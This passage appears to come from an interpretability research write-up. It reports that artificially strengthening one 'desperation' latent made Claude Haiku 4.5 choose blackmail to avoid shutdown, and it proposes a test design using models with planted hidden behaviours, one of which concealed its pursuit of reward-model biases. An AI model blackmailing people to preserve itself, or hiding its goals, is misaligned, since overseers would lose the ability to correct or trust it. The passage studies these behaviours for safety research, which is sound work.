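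The researchers also applied the method to a scenario in which an AI assistant can use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally identifies the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Among several latents related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Strengthening that latent made the model choose blackmail, while strengthening the others did not. This is evidence that the latent can cause blackmail when artificially strengthened. Showing that it normally does so would require suppressing the latent in a run where the model chooses blackmail without steering.

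None of these experiments compares updates with states in a model that has a planted secret or hidden behaviour. The model in the previous section that concealed its pursuit of supposed reward-model biases would have suited this test, but the researchers applied their lens only to its states. A direct comparison would need several such models, with the same search method and the same amount of training data for updates and states. Researchers could then count how often each search found the planted feature, and check whether removing that feature from the update, or from the state, stopped the behaviour.
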